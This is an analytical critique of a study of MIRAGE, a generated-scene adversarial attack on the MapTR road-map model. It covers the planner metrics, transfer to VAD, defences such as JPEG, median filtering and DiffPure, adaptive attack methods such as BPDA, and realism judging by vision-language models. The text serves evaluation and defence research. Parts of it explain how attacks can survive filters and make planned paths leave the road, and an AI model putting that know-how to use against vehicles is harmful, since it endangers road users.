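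The *false-stop rate* counts scenes where the path ends more than 5 metres before the goal or strays more than 3.5 metres sideways from the path planned without an attack. Unless the program has a cut-off that the paper omits, the planner never stops early, so the whole rate consists of sideways deviations, which are also dangerous but aren't stops. Consistent with this, MIRAGE's false-stop rate is 33% for both injection and removal, even though removal isn't meant to create a barrier to stop for.

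PGD's injection attack reaches 25%, even though it lowers the number of boundaries. Evidently a sufficiently wrong map can shift a path by several metres, with or without a false barrier. Wang and colleagues stress that MIRAGE leads on every planner metric for injection. Its lead over AdvPatch in false stops is large, at 33% to 5%. Its lead over PGD is eight scenes in false stops, four in off-road paths and one in path cost. The gap of eight would be about 1.3 standard errors if the two attacks had been run on separate sets of 100 scenes. Because both used the same scenes, a scene-by-scene comparison could be more precise, but the totals alone don't establish that MIRAGE is better than PGD.

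### What does the figure of 96% measure?

The MIRAGE abstract states that boundary removal corrupts 96% of planned trajectories. The figure comes from the *unsafe plan trajectory rate* (UPTR), the last column of the first table. A scene counts as unsafe if the lowest-cost path on the attacked map costs even slightly more than the lowest-cost path on the clean map.

An increase from 80 to 82, which is what one extra turn adds, is enough for a scene to count as unsafe. The metric therefore barely reflects an attack's strength. For removal attacks that delete 72%, 19% and 58% of the boundaries, the share of unsafe scenes is 95%, 95% and 96%, respectively. In the injection test, AdvPatch leaves the number of detections almost unchanged and pushes the path more than 3.5 metres aside in at most 5% of scenes, yet 87% of scenes count as unsafe.

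For removal, the metric also has a logical problem. Let $c(x)$ be the cost of a cell on the clean map and $c'(x)$ its cost on the attacked one. If the attack only deletes lines, no cell becomes more expensive, and the same holds for every path and for the cheapest path:

$$c'(x) \le c(x) \text{ for all } x \quad\Rightarrow\quad \min_P C'(P) \le \min_P C(P)$$

A perfect removal attack would score 0%, so a score of 96% means that something besides deletion is raising the cost. The removal loss rewards scattered points as well as low scores, so the surviving lines may have moved into the path. That could explain MIRAGE's result, but it doesn't explain well the 87% under an attack that barely changes the map, because small random shifts in the lines should lower the minimum path cost about as often as they raise it.

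The program may compute something different from the printed definition. It may plan a path on the attacked map but calculate that path's cost on the clean map. The path planned on the clean map already has the lowest cost there, so any other path must have an equal or higher cost. Nearly any change of route would then count as unsafe, and rates around 90% would be unsurprising. This is a guess, but it fits the numbers better than the printed definition does. Either way, the 96% means only that the planner's result changed in some respect, and it does not measure danger.

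The printed definition would be more useful for injection if its threshold were higher. When a false barrier runs from kerb to kerb, the path stays where it was but its cost rises by about 199. Counting only cost increases above, say, 150 would pick out many of these scenes, which both other metrics miss.

Lou and colleagues also use the abbreviation UPTR, but for their much stricter unsafe trajectory rate, which counts a frame only if a planned path crosses a real road boundary. MIRAGE's 96% and their highest figure for MapTR, 27%, therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show that MIRAGE is more dangerous.

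### How often does the path leave the road?

The MIRAGE study defines its closest equivalent, the *off-road rate*, in two ways. In the main text, a path is off-road if it crosses a boundary that MapTR detected in the clean images. In the appendix, it is off-road if any point lies outside the true road area. The definitions differ because MapTR makes mistakes even on clean images. It misses some kerbs, and a path over one of these counts as off-road only under the appendix's definition. It also detects some that don't exist, and a path over one of these counts only under the main text's definition.

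The off-road rate has no entry for unattacked scenes in the results tables. Under the appendix's definition, some paths might leave the road even without an attack, as they did in 10% of Lou and colleagues' frames. (Wang and colleagues do give rates of 24 and 28% for unattacked images, but they picked those images because MapTR did badly on them.)

The off-road rate without an attack is missing, but AdvPatch's injection result can stand in for it. That attack hardly changes the number of boundaries, and the planned path left the road in 3% of scenes. The rate for random scenes without an attack is probably about as low. Under MIRAGE's removal attack, the rate was 52%. The gap is large enough that the effect of removal looks solid, even if the two tests used different sets of scenes. This planner often drives off the road when MapTR loses more than half of its boundaries.

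The number of deleted boundaries poorly predicts how often this happens. AdvPatch removes 1.56 boundaries per scene and has a rate of 39%, while MIRAGE removes three times as many and has a rate of 52%. PGD removes still more, but its rate of 55% is not meaningfully different from MIRAGE's in 100 scenes. Presumably one missing kerb is enough if it lies between the car and a short cut.

The goal's location matters for the same reason. If the goal lies straight ahead on a straight road, crossing the kerb doesn't help the planner reach it, even when the kerb is missing from the map. If the goal lies round a bend, the planner can shorten its path by cutting the corner once the boundary disappears. Wang and colleagues use the same start and goal for the clean and attacked maps, but they don't say how they chose them.

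Wang and colleagues' test seems to produce unsafe paths more readily than Lou and colleagues'. The original early-turn patch caused unsafe paths in 21% of frames, on roads selected for their vulnerability to it. The reimplemented patch caused them in 39%, on random roads and without a search for the best position. However, the two attacks have different goals. Lou and colleagues also used a different planner, Hybrid A*, which considers only paths that a car can steer, whereas Wang and colleagues' grid search can change direction at every cell for a small penalty. A planner with a realistic turning circle might leave the road less often on the same maps.

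### Transfer to VAD

Wang and colleagues also fed the attacked images to VAD, a driving model that plans a path directly from camera images. They optimised the images against MapTR alone, without using VAD's weights. The table shows how far VAD's three-second path moved from the one it planned on clean images, first on average over the path and then at its end.

| Attack | Removal: average / end | Injection: average / end |
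|---|---|---|
| Pixel PGD | 0.460 / 0.746 m | 0.435 / 0.688 m |
| AdvPatch | 0.464 / 0.757 m | 0.442 / 0.695 m |
| MIRAGE | 0.538 / 0.871 m | 0.454 / 0.694 m |

Of the attacks that remove boundaries, MIRAGE moves the planner's path furthest. Wang and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that semantic attacks threaten end-to-end driving models the attacker knows nothing about.

The two baselines cast some doubt on this. PGD can alter every pixel and AdvPatch covers only two small rectangles, yet their average deviations differ by less than a centimetre for both removal and injection. AdvPatch's injection images barely change the number of boundaries in MapTR's map, but they still move VAD's path by 0.442 metres. Much of the deviation may therefore come from something common to all the tests and unrelated to the attacks, such as how the test program resizes images or handles VAD's memory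 of earlier frames. Running clean images through the same program would measure this common part. If it is about 0.45 metres, MIRAGE adds only 8 or 9 centimetres for removal and almost nothing for injection. Some of that added deviation could also come from redrawing the scene.

VAD is also related to MapTR, the model the attack targets. Wang and colleagues call VAD an entirely different driving model, but in their review of earlier work they cite it as one of the driving systems that incorporate MapTR. Lou and colleagues likewise note that end-to-end models often contain a map module similar to MapTR. An attack on MapTR is more likely to carry over to a related model than to one with a different design.

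The deviations are small compared with those in Lou and colleagues' tests on VAD, where the average path error rose from 0.77 metres to about 3.7. Lou and colleagues applied their attacks to VAD directly. They also measured the error against a different reference, which cannot have been VAD's own clean path because the error without an attack would then have been zero.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weak injection result to VAD's use of several frames, which dilutes a change to any one of them. The removal attack also changes only one frame, so this doesn't explain why removal worked better. Dilution is still plausible in general, and it applies to map models with a memory, such as MapTracker. Hu and colleagues argue that such models can use earlier frames to rebuild an element that an attack has corrupted. Standard MapTR predicts each map without using earlier frames, so it can't restore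 a missing kerb that it detected half a second earlier.

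## Why do JPEG compression, median filtering and diffusion purification leave most of the effect in place?

A vehicle can alter its camera images before the map model receives them, to destroy whatever an attacker has added. Wang and colleagues applied three such defences to the images from their main tests: JPEG compression, a median filter, and DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. The median filter restored 81% of the boundaries that pixel PGD had removed, but only 36% of those that MIRAGE had removed.

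From results like these, they conclude that current defences have a "categorical gap". They argue that all three defences assume an attack leaves some statistical oddity in the image, such as fine-grained noise, and that a plausible scene contains no such oddity. The way the defences work supports much of this argument. However, the pixel attack in the comparison was not adapted to the defences, and adapted attacks have broken several of them before.

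### One block of pixels under JPEG

JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. The encoder separates brightness from colour, cuts each into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and applies the discrete cosine transform. This transform describes a block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard, and gives each pattern a coefficient:

$$F(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

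Here $f(x,y)$ is the brightness of a pixel, $C(0) = 1/\sqrt{2}$, and $C$ is 1 for all other values. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds to a whole number. The decoder multiplies this number by the step size. A coefficient smaller than half its step becomes zero, and its pattern disappears from the block.

JPEG uses larger rounding steps for fine patterns than for broad ones. In the usual brightness table at quality 75, the step is 8 for the uniform tone and around 50 for the finest patterns.

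The shadow in the earlier example lowered pixel values from 0.5 to 0.3, a drop of 51 grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale. For the uniform tone, both cosines are 1, so the coefficient is the sum of the 64 pixel values divided by 8, or eight times their average. In a block entirely in shadow, the coefficient drops by $8 \times 51 = 408$, or 51 quantisation steps of 8. Rounding can change it by at most 4, which shifts the block's average by half a grey level.

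The shadow's edge also survives JPEG compression. If the edge runs vertically through the middle of a block, it changes the coefficient for the lowest nonzero horizontal frequency by about 185. JPEG rounds that coefficient to the nearest multiple of 6, which shifts it by at most 3, so nearly all of the change remains.

Suppose noise moves every pixel up or down by 25 levels at random, about as much as the pixel PGD attack allows. The transform preserves the total energy of the noise and spreads it evenly over the 64 coefficients, so each has a typical size of 25. Where the step is 50, about two thirds of the coefficients are smaller than 25 and round to zero, compared with only about one in eight where the step is 8.

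Across the table, about 27 of the 64 coefficients should round to zero, so JPEG at this quality leaves much of the strong noise in place. It removes somewhat more from colour images, because noise that differs between the three colour channels partly cancels out in the brightness, and JPEG stores colour more coarsely.

### The middle value of nine

A 3 by 3 median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the nine values in the square around it. This removes isolated outliers and keeps anything that covers most of the square.

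If a shadow darkens a uniform patch of road from a pixel value of 150 to 99, all nine values in a 3×3 median filter's window become 99. Their median is also 99, so the filter leaves the shadow unchanged. For a pixel next to a straight shadow edge, six of the nine values come from its own side, so the edge stays in place. The filter preserves most lane lines for the same reason. With the focal length of about 570 pixels estimated earlier, a painted line 15 centimetres wide covers nearly three pixels at a distance of 30 metres.

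Noise of 25 levels might turn the same patch of road into this:

$$\begin{matrix}175 & 125 & 125\\ 125 & 175 & 125\\ 175 & 125 & 175\end{matrix}$$

Five of the nine values are 125, so the median filter changes the centre pixel from 175 to 125. The pixel is still 25 levels from its true value of 150, but in the opposite direction to the one the attacker chose. PGD relies on shifting each pixel in the direction of its own gradient, but the filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

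If the nine signs are independent, the median keeps the centre pixel's original sign with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \binom{8}{4}\Big/2^{8}\right) \approx 0.64$$

So 64% of the pixels still push the map in the attacker's direction and 36% push against it, which leaves a net push about 27% as strong as the original. This is a rough estimate, since real roads have texture and neighbouring gradients are not independent, but it is close to the test result, where 19% of PGD's effect remained after the median filter.

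### DiffPure: add noise, then remove it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure as a defence for image classifiers. It first mixes the attacked image $x_a$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

The function $\beta$ sets how fast the noise grows, and $t^*$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the noising process goes. A pretrained diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, adding some fresh randomness each time, and the result is passed to the classifier.

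The idea is that enough noise hides the difference between an attacked image and a clean one. Nie and colleagues prove that as the noise grows, the distributions of noised clean images and noised attacked images can only become more alike. But noise hides the scene as well. Their second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat{x}$ can end up from the clean image $x$, with high probability:

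$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{e^{2g} - 1} + C_2\,g$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change, $g$ is half the integral of $\beta$ from 0 to $t^*$, and the factors $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $t^*$. The last two terms grow with the noise, while the first never shrinks, so the theorem describes only the error that purification can add. The bound is tightest at $t^* = 0$, where DiffPure does nothing.

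In experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as $t^*$ increased, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The best $t^*$ was 0.075 for noise with a limit per pixel, 0.1 for noise with a limit on its total size, and 0.15 for an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

At $t^* = 0.1$, the usual noise schedule multiplies the image by about 0.95 and the noise by about 0.32. These models scale pixels from −1 to 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 grey levels relative to the slightly faded image. In a single pixel, that would nearly hide a shadow of 51 levels. But averaging over an 8 by 8 block reduces the noise to about 5 levels and leaves the shadow at 51, so the shadow is still clear in the diffusion model's input. Speckle of 25 levels averages out to about 3 in the same block, and its pixel-by-pixel pattern is hidden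 by the stronger noise. The model fills in ordinary asphalt because its training photographs rarely contain such speckle.

Nie and colleagues, who developed DiffPure, name two limitations that matter for road scenes. The method was too slow for real-time use, whereas MapTR predicts about 11 maps per second. It also cannot defend against colour-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. Those corruptions include the colour shifts that Hosseini and Poovendran used as a semantic attack in 2018.

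More generally, a defence that rebuilds images with a generator may also fail because the generator can itself produce images that fool the model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested this on Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one its generator can produce. They used that same generator to make handwritten digits that the classifier misread. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged, because the generator can already produce them exactly. The real version was imperfect and altered them, and the attack they eventually built against it succeeded only 45% of the time.

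MIRAGE's images also come from a generator of realistic scenes, and DiffPure also moves images towards those typical of its diffusion model's training data. If the two models have learned similar distributions of street scenes, DiffPure should leave a MIRAGE shadow mostly in place. It does redraw some detail, as Defense-GAN did, so it probably weakens the attack without removing it.

### How much each defence recovers

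Recovery is the share of an attack's effect on the detection count that a defence undoes. With $n$ for the average number of road boundaries that MapTR detects per scene,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{n_{\text{defended}} - n_{\text{attacked}}}{n_{\text{clean}} - n_{\text{attacked}}}$$

The clean boundary count for the removal scenes is 8.14. PGD lowers it to 2.28 and the median filter raises it to 7.01, recovering 4.73 of the 5.86 lost boundaries, or 81%. MIRAGE lowers the count to 3.44 and the filter raises it to 5.12, recovering 1.68 of the 4.70 lost, or 36%. The table shows the count after each defence, with the recovery in brackets.

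| Removal attack | No defence | JPEG | Median | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel PGD | 2.28 | 5.45 (54%) | 7.01 (81%) | 6.99 (80%) |
| AdvPatch | 6.58 | 7.61 (66%) | 7.93 (87%) | 7.89 (84%) |
| MIRAGE | 3.44 | 4.35 (19%) | 5.12 (36%) | 4.97 (33%) |

Every defence reverses at least twice as large a share of PGD's effect as of MIRAGE's, even though PGD removes more boundaries to begin with and probably pushes their scores further below the threshold, which should make them harder to recover. The defences evidently damage PGD's pattern badly.

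Part of MIRAGE's effect also seems to come from something other than shadows or wetness. JPEG and the median filter barely change a broad shadow, as the worked examples show, yet they undo a fifth to a third of the removals. Those removals presumably depend on fine detail in the generated images, which the search can use as long as it survives the denoiser.

Wang and colleagues describe PGD's counts as essentially back to clean after all three defences, which is fair for the median filter and DiffPure. After JPEG, however, 2.69 of the 8.14 boundaries (33%) are still missing, close to the 37% missing under MIRAGE with the median filter.

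We also can't conclude from restored counts that the vehicle would be safe, because the results with defences don't include the planner. Without defences, AdvPatch left 1.56 boundaries missing per scene, and the planned path went off the road in 39% of scenes. PGD leaves 1.13 missing even after the median filter, which may well be enough to send the planned path across a kerb occasionally.

A defence can also damage clean images, but the table of defence results has no row for clean images after each defence. AdvPatch's injection images are nearly clean photographs, so they can again stand in. Their count was 8.91 with no defence, 8.97 with JPEG, 8.94 with the median filter and 8.96 with DiffPure. Measured by counts, the defences seem to do little harm to ordinary photographs.

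The effect of redrawing the scenes is harder to rule out. Redrawing may itself remove some boundaries, and a filter can't restore detail that MIRAGE's generator has lost. Suppose redrawing removed 2.6 of the 4.7 missing boundaries and no filter could restore them. The median filter would then have undone 1.68 of the remaining 2.1, or about 80%, as much as for PGD. A loss that large seems unlikely, given how little DiffPure's redrawing affected photographs, but the published counts don't rule it out.

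The appendix mentions code for six families of defence, but the paper reports results for only three. Results for the rest would be useful, particularly if they include filters with a reach of more than three pixels.

### DiffPure removes most of the invented boundaries

The pattern changes for boundary injection. MIRAGE raised the average count to 10.89. JPEG lowered it to 10.76, the median filter to 10.29 and DiffPure to 9.42. Wang and colleagues measure the attack's effect as 1.88 extra boundaries. On that basis, JPEG removes 7% of the effect, the median filter 32% and DiffPure 78%. (They also state that 24% remains after DiffPure. The two figures add up to more than 100% because one uses the clean count of 9.01 and the other 8.97.)

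Diffusion purification recovers 80% of PGD's removals and 78% of MIRAGE's injections, which is hard to reconcile with a categorical difference between the two kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the injections are an exception. They suggest that purification smooths away the synthetic features that resemble boundaries but leaves the shadows and textures that hide real ones. They didn't test this explanation.

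Another explanation is that the false boundaries depend on the particular noise that MIRAGE keeps fixed during its search. If so, the fresh noise that DiffPure adds to the finished image would remove them. JPEG compression had almost no effect on them, so they don't seem to consist of very fine detail, but they may still be a fragile arrangement that no ordinary street contains.

Recovery is not meaningful here for PGD and AdvPatch because both lowered the number of boundaries. After the median filter, PGD's injection images had 9.20 boundaries per scene, 0.23 more than the clean photographs. This is consistent with PGD creating some false boundaries while destroying real ones, though the surplus is small.

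### Was the pixel attack at a disadvantage?

Wang and colleagues computed PGD's noise for MapTR alone and then applied the defences to the perturbed images. Their test therefore covers an attacker who doesn't expect a defence. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defence and optimises the attack against it. Athalye and colleagues say that anyone who proposes a defence must attempt such an attack on it.

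MIRAGE wasn't optimised against JPEG compression or median filtering either. But each of its iterations includes a noising and denoising pass much like DiffPure's, applied to latents instead of images. If the denoiser erases a change, that change has no effect on the loss, so the search doesn't favour it. MIRAGE is therefore already optimised against a process very similar to purification, while PGD is not.

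PGD's limit of 25 levels per pixel also allows smooth changes. An attacker who expects JPEG could shift each 8 by 8 block of each colour channel as a whole. A brightness shift of 25 levels changes the block's uniform-tone coefficient by 200, or 25 quantisation steps, so it would survive as well as a shadow does. The attacker would have 95,400 values to adjust across the six images, compared with 127,200 in MIRAGE's latents. The images would look blocky and nobody would mistake the change for a shadow, but neither JPEG nor a small median filter would remove it.

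In general, an attacker doesn't have to devise such patterns by hand, because the optimiser can find them if the defence is part of the calculation. A difficulty with JPEG is that rounding has no useful gradient, since a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded coefficient as it was. Athalye and colleagues get round this with *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). For a model $f$ and a defence $g$ that changes the image only slightly, they use

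$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The program compresses the image, runs the model on the compressed version, and computes the gradient with respect to that version. It then applies the gradient to the uncompressed image as though compression had changed nothing. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many iterations the errors matter little.

For defences with random elements, they average the gradient over many random draws, a technique they call expectation over transformation (EOT).

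They tested these methods on nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Seven of the nine relied on gradients being hard to compute, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the broken defences, by Guo and colleagues, was a set of image transformations that included JPEG compression. Its strongest versions kept accuracy above 60% on ImageNet photographs in the original tests, but the adaptive attack reduced that to 0%. Wang and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues' work as a source for filtering defences.

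Later work supports this explanation for simple filters. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that JPEG, mean filters and Gaussian filters leave clean images largely unchanged, so BPDA's approximation holds well for them. A 3 by 3 median filter probably behaves similarly. It also has a usable gradient of its own, because each output value comes from one identifiable pixel.

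None of the studies discussed here reports an attack on MapTR that runs PGD through these filters at every step. But there is little reason to think that such an attack would do as poorly as PGD did in Wang and colleagues' test, particularly with a limit of 25 levels per pixel, when studies on classifiers commonly allow 8.

### Adaptive attacks on diffusion purification

DiffPure is harder to attack in this way. It changes even clean images considerably, so treating it as if it did nothing gives a poor gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found BPDA much less effective against diffusion purifiers. Computing the true gradient means backpropagating through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, and the gradient also varies with the random noise.

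Nie and colleagues knew about the problem and estimated the gradient with a numerical shortcut, the adjoint method. They reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, meaning accuracy under attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8 levels.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned earlier robustness estimates for diffusion defences. To compute the gradient, they replaced the full denoising process with a shorter one that they could differentiate directly, and averaged over 20 random draws. DiffPure's robust accuracy under a PGD attack was 74.4% with adjoint-method gradients and 46.8% with theirs. For GDMP, another diffusion defence, robust accuracy fell from 75.6% against BPDA to 24.1% with their gradients.

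DiffPure lost more than a third of its reported robustness, but its 46.8% accuracy is still far better than that of an undefended classifier, which such an attack reduces almost to zero. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes an improved purifier, also judged earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient and tested it using full gradients, more iterations and more random draws.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested diffusion purification by giving the attacker the exact random noise that the defence would use. It concluded that these defences mostly rely on randomness to dodge an attack and lack the ability to purify it. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), robust accuracy falls to 16.8% once an evaluation controls for randomness this way. A real attacker wouldn't know the noise in advance, so the figure doesn't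 estimate practical risk, but it does suggest that denoising contributes less to robustness than randomness does.

The original DiffPure experiments gave an early sign of this. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising procedure with a deterministic one, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, although accuracy on clean images rose slightly.

In *DiffBreak*, a later and sharper criticism, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu reject the claim that purification moves attacked images back to natural ones. They argue that a gradient attack effectively targets the diffusion model, so that the purifier's output becomes adversarial. They attribute purification's apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients and poor test procedures. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) summarises the *DiffBreak* results as showing that low-frequency perturbations guided by human perception can make standard diffusion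 purification collapse.

That result matters for the comparison with MIRAGE because it involves smooth changes that an attacker can optimise directly against the defence, without a street-scene generator or a shadow. Smoothness seems to explain much of why an attack survives purification, and realism may not be essential. Wesego and Rooshenas report something similar for their purifier, TARO, which combines denoising at several noise levels. Its basic form was less effective at correcting smoother, more widespread distortions.

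*FlowPure* (2025) also notes that researchers have often overestimated the robustness of diffusion purification. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) finds purification defences particularly susceptible when the attacker computes gradients accurately. The first paper proposes its own defence and the second its own attack framework, so neither is a neutral survey.

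Such attacks take a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), attacking a weak diffusion purifier with nine steps took two A100 processors two days, at about 16 images per processor per day. The estimated worst-case robustness was 14.1% after 100 iterations. Part of that loss comes from the defence itself, because its random redrawing sometimes makes the classifier misread an image it would otherwise get right. An attack on MapTR would need gradients through six purified images at once. Still, Athalye and colleagues advise against counting an attacker's computing time as protection. MIRAGE's own search also already computes gradients through six denoising steps for six images.

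All these figures come from image classifiers, mostly on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The numbers won't carry over to a map model, but the reasons for the failures don't depend on what the model predicts. A fair comparison would optimise both PGD and MIRAGE through each defence, then measure recovery again. MIRAGE might gain from this too, for instance by finding false boundaries that survive fresh noise.

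Wang and colleagues' claim is still useful in a narrower form. MIRAGE's removals largely survive JPEG compression and median filtering even though the attack uses no knowledge of either, which makes it more dangerous when the attacker doesn't know what processing a car applies. Work on classifiers is consistent with this. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists low speed and poor performance against unrestricted adversarial examples, the class that includes generated scenes, as two major limitations of existing purification methods.

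### Certificates for small changes

Since adaptive attacks have broken so many defences, some researchers prefer a mathematical guarantee, or certificate, that no change below a certain size can alter a model's answer. A common method for large networks is *randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, the result cannot change as long as the attacker's change $\delta$ satisfies

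$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of all squared changes and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. (In practice, the program uses a cautious estimate of $p$ from a limited number of votes.)

With $\sigma = 0.5$, which is already very heavy noise for pixel values between 0 and 1, and 99% of the votes, the limit is $0.5 \times 2.33 \approx 1.16$. An image of 424 by 800 pixels has 1,017,600 values. The shadow in the earlier example changes 15% of them by 0.2, so its size is

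$$0.2\,\sqrt{0.15 \times 1{,}017{,}600} \approx 78$$

This is 67 times the limit. To cover it with the same share of votes, $\sigma$ would have to be about 34, which is 34 times the full range from black to white. No road would be visible in such an image.

The pixel noise that Wang and colleagues allow can also far exceed the certified limit of 1.16. If every value moves by 0.1, the change has a size of about 101. A change within the limit, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by at most roughly 0.3 of a grey level, so certificates of this kind cover only changes far weaker than either attack. Certificates that limit the change per pixel have a similar gap. The guarantee on the digit classifier that Song and colleagues attacked in 2018 covered changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, so it does not cover a shadow that darkens pixels by 0.2.

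Smoothing would also need some adaptation to work with MapTR, because MapTR outputs lists of lines, which are not as straightforward to vote on as classes.

A certificate for shadows would have to measure change differently, for example by a few numbers that describe a shadow's position, width and darkness. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 framework by Yuan, Wang and Su that certifies robustness to changes in the latent space of a GAN. Such a guarantee can cover large changes in pixel values, but it holds only for images that the generator can produce, which may not include a real shadow on a road.

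## How is the realism of an attacked scene judged, and how reliable is the judgement?

MIRAGE poses a new kind of problem only if its images look like ordinary roads, because a car maker could screen out garbled images without needing a defence against plausible shadows. Wang and colleagues therefore asked two vision-language models (VLMs) whether the attacked images showed scenes that a driver could meet. Each VLM accepted roughly four in five, but the two seldom rejected the same images, and neither could check whether the kerb was still where it should be.

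### Two judges, 1,000 images

The judges are two small open-weight models, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They received five categories of 200 images, without labels. One category contains clean photographs of the nuScenes scenes from the main tests, and three contain the same scenes after an attack by MIRAGE, pixel PGD or AdvPatch. The fifth contains frames taken at regular intervals from a video Wang and colleagues recorded on public roads.

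For each image, a judge had to describe the scene, list up to three cues for or against its realism, answer yes or no to whether a human driver would "plausibly encounter this exact scene", and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The table gives each judge's share of yes answers, followed by the average confidence ratings.

| Images | InternVL3 accepts | Gemma accepts | InternVL3 confidence | Gemma confidence |
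|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own recording | 100% | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Clean nuScenes | 96.5% | 98.5% | 4.89 | 4.93 |
| MIRAGE | 79.9% | 84.4% | 4.65 | 4.82 |
| Pixel PGD | 52.0% | 28.0% | 4.37 | 4.95 |
| AdvPatch | 8.5% | 0.0% | 4.07 | 5.00 |

(The MIRAGE rates cannot come from exactly 200 images. They fit 159 and 168 out of 199, so one image probably dropped out.)

The confidence scores carry little information. Gemma's average is above 4.8 in every category, including PGD, where InternVL3 often reached the opposite verdict.

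Each MIRAGE rate has a standard error of just under three points, so chance explains neither the gap to PGD nor the gap to clean photographs. Wang and colleagues call the rates "on par with clean nuScenes" in their conclusion, but InternVL3 rejects MIRAGE images almost six times as often as clean ones (20.1% versus 3.5%), and Gemma ten times as often (15.6% versus 1.5%). The generator, rather than the attack, may cause some of these rejections. Testing this would require showing the judges the same scenes redrawn without an attack, a control that the detection counts also lack.

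Wang and colleagues say that steering with text makes the images more realistic, and cite this study as evidence. However, the study does not report separate rates for steered and unsteered images. If the images come from the main runs, as seems likely from their number, then at least the half made for injection attacks was not steered towards shadows or wet roads.

### Did the test favour MIRAGE?

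The judges' prompt lists suspicious features to look for, including "geometric noise overlays" and "high-frequency perturbations", which closely describe pixel noise and optimised patches. The list has no comparable entry for the typical faults of image generators, such as a car with a melted outline or a lane line that ends for no reason. However, the prompt also covers lane geometry, lighting and shadows. It includes an instruction to ignore sensor noise and compression artefacts, which should, if anything, lead the judges to overlook some of PGD's speckle.

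The judges' reasons often repeat wording from the prompt. InternVL3 accepted one PGD image because the scene "lacks any high-frequency perturbations", even though PGD had spread noise over the whole picture. When the judges do describe PGD's noise as high-frequency, they may also be repeating the prompt, so their wording is weak evidence about the noise.

The strength of the PGD attack also matters. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, its limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Noise that uses the full limit at every pixel has a PSNR of 20 dB at 0.1 and 30 dB at 8/255, while MIRAGE's unsteered images average between 26.8 and 30.5 dB. Weaker noise would be harder to spot, but it would also delete fewer boundaries. A fairer comparison would lower PGD's limit until it deletes 58% of the boundaries, as MIRAGE does, and then count how many of the PGD images pass.

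The AdvPatch rates are for photographs with a rectangle of coloured noise pasted in. In Lou and colleagues' road trials, the cameras photographed an actual board, so the picture was real, however odd the board looked. A rate of 0% therefore doesn't mean that drivers could never come across such a board.

Each judge looked at one camera view at a time. Based on the numbers, each attacked scene seems to have been shown in only one view, probably from the front or back camera. AdvPatch changes only those two views, so if the views had been chosen at random, about two thirds of its images would have been untouched photographs, and most of those would have been judged realistic.

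A judge that sees only one view cannot notice that a shadow stops at the edge of the image and is missing from the next view. A scene also has six views, and any of them can look wrong. If each view passed independently 82% of the time, all six would pass in only 30% of scenes. The views are surely not independent, so the real figure should be higher, but it cannot exceed the pass rate of the least convincing view.

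No human raters took part, so nobody knows how the two models' verdicts on these images compare with people's.

### When 75% agreement is close to chance

Suppose two judges look at 200 images. The numbers in this table are invented but close to the MIRAGE results.

| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 139 | 21 | 160 |
| Judge A rejects | 29 | 11 | 40 |
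| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

They agree on 150 of the 200 images, or 75%. But two judges who accept most images would often agree even if they answered at random. With acceptance rates of 80% and 84%, random answers would both be yes for 67.2% of the images and both no for 3.2%, which makes 70.4% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges actually use. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

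$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.704}{1 - 0.704} \approx 0.16$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, at least one judge rejects 61 images, but both reject only 11 of them, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

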